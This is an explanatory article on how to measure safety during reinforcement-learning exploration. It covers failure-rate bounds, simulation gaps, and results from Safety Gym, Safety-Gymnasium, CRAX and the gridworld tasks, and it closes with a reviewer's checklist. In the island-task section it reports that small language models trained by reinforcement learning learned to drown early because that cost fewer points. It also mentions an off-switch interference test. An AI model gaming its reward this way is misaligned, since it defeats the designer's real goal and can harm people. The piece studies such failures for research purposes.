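| 1,000 in 25 episodes, 0 in the rest | 0.025 | 0.98 | 1,000 |

The three agents did equal damage if each unit of cost represents a little wear on a motor, but if an episode with a cost of 1,000 means that somebody was hurt, only the last column shows it. Catastrophes also need a separate count, because one can go unnoticed in a total that includes thousands of minor collisions.

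In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. All four safe-learning methods they tracked on it met the budget for violations at the end of training. Three had exceeded it earlier in training, one by more than the whole budget on average. The fourth stayed within the budget but barely learned to run.

Catastrophes are usually too rare to show whether an agent is becoming safer, so a designer should also count near misses and takeovers by a backup policy or mentor. The supervised agent in Pong caused no catastrophes but kept attempting them, so a designer who counted only catastrophes might have removed the Blocker that was blocking them. Fewer takeovers are a good sign only if harm has not increased, because a monitor that misses dangers also intervenes less often.

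The record should also include the reward that the agent gave up, because a robot that never moves has no safety violations in most tests.

### How many clean episodes are enough

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, independently of the others, the probability that it completes n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n. After n episodes without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 episodes, that upper bound is 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 episodes.

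A test without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per episode has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without one. If the designer wants at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the next 10,000 episodes, the risk per episode can be no more than about one in a million, and supporting that takes 3 million episodes without one.

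The bound applies to a fixed policy, but an exploring agent's policy keeps changing. Thousands of safe episodes late in training are weak evidence about the risk at the beginning, when the agent had learned least. To estimate how often a method causes a catastrophe at some point in training, a tester has to repeat training from scratch and count each run as one trial. For so few trials, the exact bound after n runs without a catastrophe is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It is 63% after three clean runs, 26% after ten and 14% after twenty. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

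Published experiments usually use far fewer runs. Ray and colleagues used three per task, and Tomilin and colleagues used ten for most of their results. When Tomilin and colleagues tried twenty, they found that a few runs can also look misleadingly consistent. On two of their eight tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, and the range of uncertainty widened when they added the other seventeen.

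Episodes that share a cause are not independent. Three hundred safe trips on dry roads are no evidence that a car is safe on ice. A tester who knows where the danger lies can use fewer trips by testing only there. If a car can fail only on ice and one trip in a thousand is icy, 3,000 clean trips on ice are evidence that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of icy trips, and so on fewer than one in a million trips overall. The overall figure does not hold if the car can also fail for a reason the tester has not thought of.

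### Testing in simulation first

A real-world test can cause the accidents it is supposed to rule out. Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 episodes without a failure, and an agent whose true rate is 1% would fail about 30 times in that many episodes if nobody stopped it. Real-world tests are also slow. A single robot would need almost six years of nonstop running to complete 3 million one-minute episodes. Tomilin and colleagues' simulator runs about a million steps per second on one graphics processor on its faster tasks, so it could complete 3 million episodes of 1,000 steps in about 50 minutes.

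But the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. Suppose one real episode in 10,000 involves a hazard that the simulator omits and the agent cannot handle. After 3 million simulated episodes without a failure, the tester would put the risk below one in a million, but the real risk would be at least 100 times that. Running more simulated episodes would tighten the bound without correcting the error. Real trials are still needed to check the simulator, but there are usually too few to establish a low failure rate on their own. Fifty trials without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below about 6%.

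### The island task

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight safety problems on small grids. Each task has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that scores what the designer really wants. In one task, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a detour that leaves it movable. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box into the corner earns a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the detour earns 43 on both.

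The safe exploration task takes place on an island. The agent, a robot that is not waterproof, has to walk to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for each step. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. At every step the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, and it should keep that distance above zero even while it is learning.

In this task, the hidden performance function is identical to the visible reward, so an agent that steps into the water a hundred times before learning the route gets the same final score as one that never does. Leike and colleagues therefore counted these accidents separately. Both standard agents they tested learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Each agent ignored its distance from the water because neither algorithm could use it as a constraint.

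Some language models can now do this task without practice. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that all four 2025 models tested came close to the maximum score on a text version that didn't explain the goal or the dangers. But when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the task by reinforcement learning, those with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They seemed to mistake it for the goal, since both end the episode, and drowning early loses fewer points than wandering. The same incentive makes a hurrying robot crash. A model with 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal in one training run, but the result did not hold across runs.

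Çağatan and Zhao also found a model that behaved safely by accident. In a task that tests whether an agent interferes with its own off switch, the model mistook the square that shuts it down for an object to collect. It scored well because it walked straight onto the square, which the hidden function rewards.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to test exploration with more realistic movement. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The robot can be a simple point, a car or the four-legged Doggo. Depending on the task, it has to avoid marked areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The layout changes in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route. A cost signal, separate from the reward, is 1 at every step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise.

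The study compared five agents on 18 versions of these tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that ignored unsafe steps. The Lagrangian versions of both adjusted a penalty for unsafe steps during training, while constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricted each update with the aim of staying within the limit. All figures are relative to PPO.

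| Agent | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian agents came close to the limit by the end of training, but they lost at least two thirds of the reward. Over all of training, they caused about a quarter as much harm per step as an agent trained without regard to safety. CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the limit on almost every task. This contradicted the earlier paper by Achiam and colleagues, in which CPO had done better than Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attributed the difference to approximation errors that matter more on harder tasks. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward, so the low level of harm it caused there doesn't count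 as a success.

### Where the successors stand

The software that linked Safety Gym to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark and added speed limits, more robots and tasks for several agents at once. On the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced safety violations by 98% but earned 45% less reward. Navigation was much harder. When the point robot had to press buttons, seven of the eight safe-learning methods exceeded the limit on violations, and the eighth stayed within it but earned no reward.

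Researchers still use Safety-Gymnasium. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) used it to test filters that replace unsafe actions before the agent carries them out, and found that even approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training. *HASARD* (2025) tests agents that see their surroundings from a first-person view, because many earlier benchmarks were simple two-dimensional puzzles or gave the agent a robot's measurements directly.

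CRAX has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods for 500 million steps per run, and none was best in every combination of task and difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the final limit in 96% of the 24 combinations, but it had the highest reward of the safe agents in only two. P3O, which increases its penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, had the highest reward in eight but was safe in only 71%. When the agents had to learn from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. The comparison did not include methods that learn a model of the environment, such as SOOPER, which stayed within its limits throughout its own tests.

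*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks for language-model agents. Most test how finished agents behave. Thirty-four of the 40 run in simplified sandboxes, and 24 report an agent's safety but not its usefulness. None has had its results checked against real incidents.

### What benchmarks leave out

In most benchmarks, the agent can cause the same harm again and again. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode allows 250,000 of them in a training run of 10,000 episodes, the length that Ray and colleagues used for the simpler robots. This may be reasonable for scratches, but not for deaths. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that Safety-Gymnasium limits expected total cost and does not test whether the agent survives. A stricter test would end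 the whole training run at the first catastrophe and record how far the agent got.

Benchmarks also give the agent information it would rarely have outside them. In Safety Gym, the robot has separate sensor readings for each type of object, and the cost signal identifies every unsafe contact immediately. A warehouse robot receives no such signal when it cracks a pallet or frightens somebody. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* comes somewhat closer to real conditions. Its agents learn from a one-bit warning and must work out what makes an action dangerous, though in a real application someone would still have to supply the warning.

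An agent that avoids one kind of hazard may not avoid another. Safety Gym has several kinds, but in Ray and colleagues' experiments a step on a marked area counted as much as hitting a vase, and no mistake trapped the agent beyond the end of the episode. Li and colleagues found that only two of 40 agent benchmarks explicitly weight harm by its severity. They also ran twelve language models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model when users asked for harmful actions but the safest against malicious instructions hidden in the data it read, a difference that a single safety score would not show.

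Tuning can also decide the result. In one CRAX task, Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far the policy could change in a single update, and the rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking a method that had been ahead. A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best one has partly fitted the method to the test. With a real robot, every discarded setting would also have been a training run with its own accidents, and the total should include them. Language models may have read about a public test during training, so Çağatan and Zhao left all explanations out of their prompts.

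Leaving out bad runs causes a similar problem, because readers judging a safety claim most need to see the worst runs. Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of their 20 runs to make the averages less noisy.

Meeting a cost limit is not evidence that a safety method works if the task is too easy. On two of the easiest CRAX tasks, even the agent that ignored costs finished within the limit.

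### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can ask the following questions about any claim that an agent explored safely:

1. Does the count of harm start with the first action, and does it include tuning runs, discarded runs and the collection of initial data?
2. Does the report give the number of catastrophes and the worst episode as well as the average?
3. How many independent training runs were there, and what failure rate can that number rule out?
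4. Does an agent that ignores safety fail the same test, and how much of its reward does the safe agent give up?
5. How often did a person or a backup policy step in, and what would have happened otherwise?
6. Which warnings, sensors and maps did the agent have, and will it have them where people intend to use it?
7. Did the test include hazards that the designers had not used for tuning?
8. If the test took place in simulation, which real measurements show that the simulator gets the dangerous situations right?
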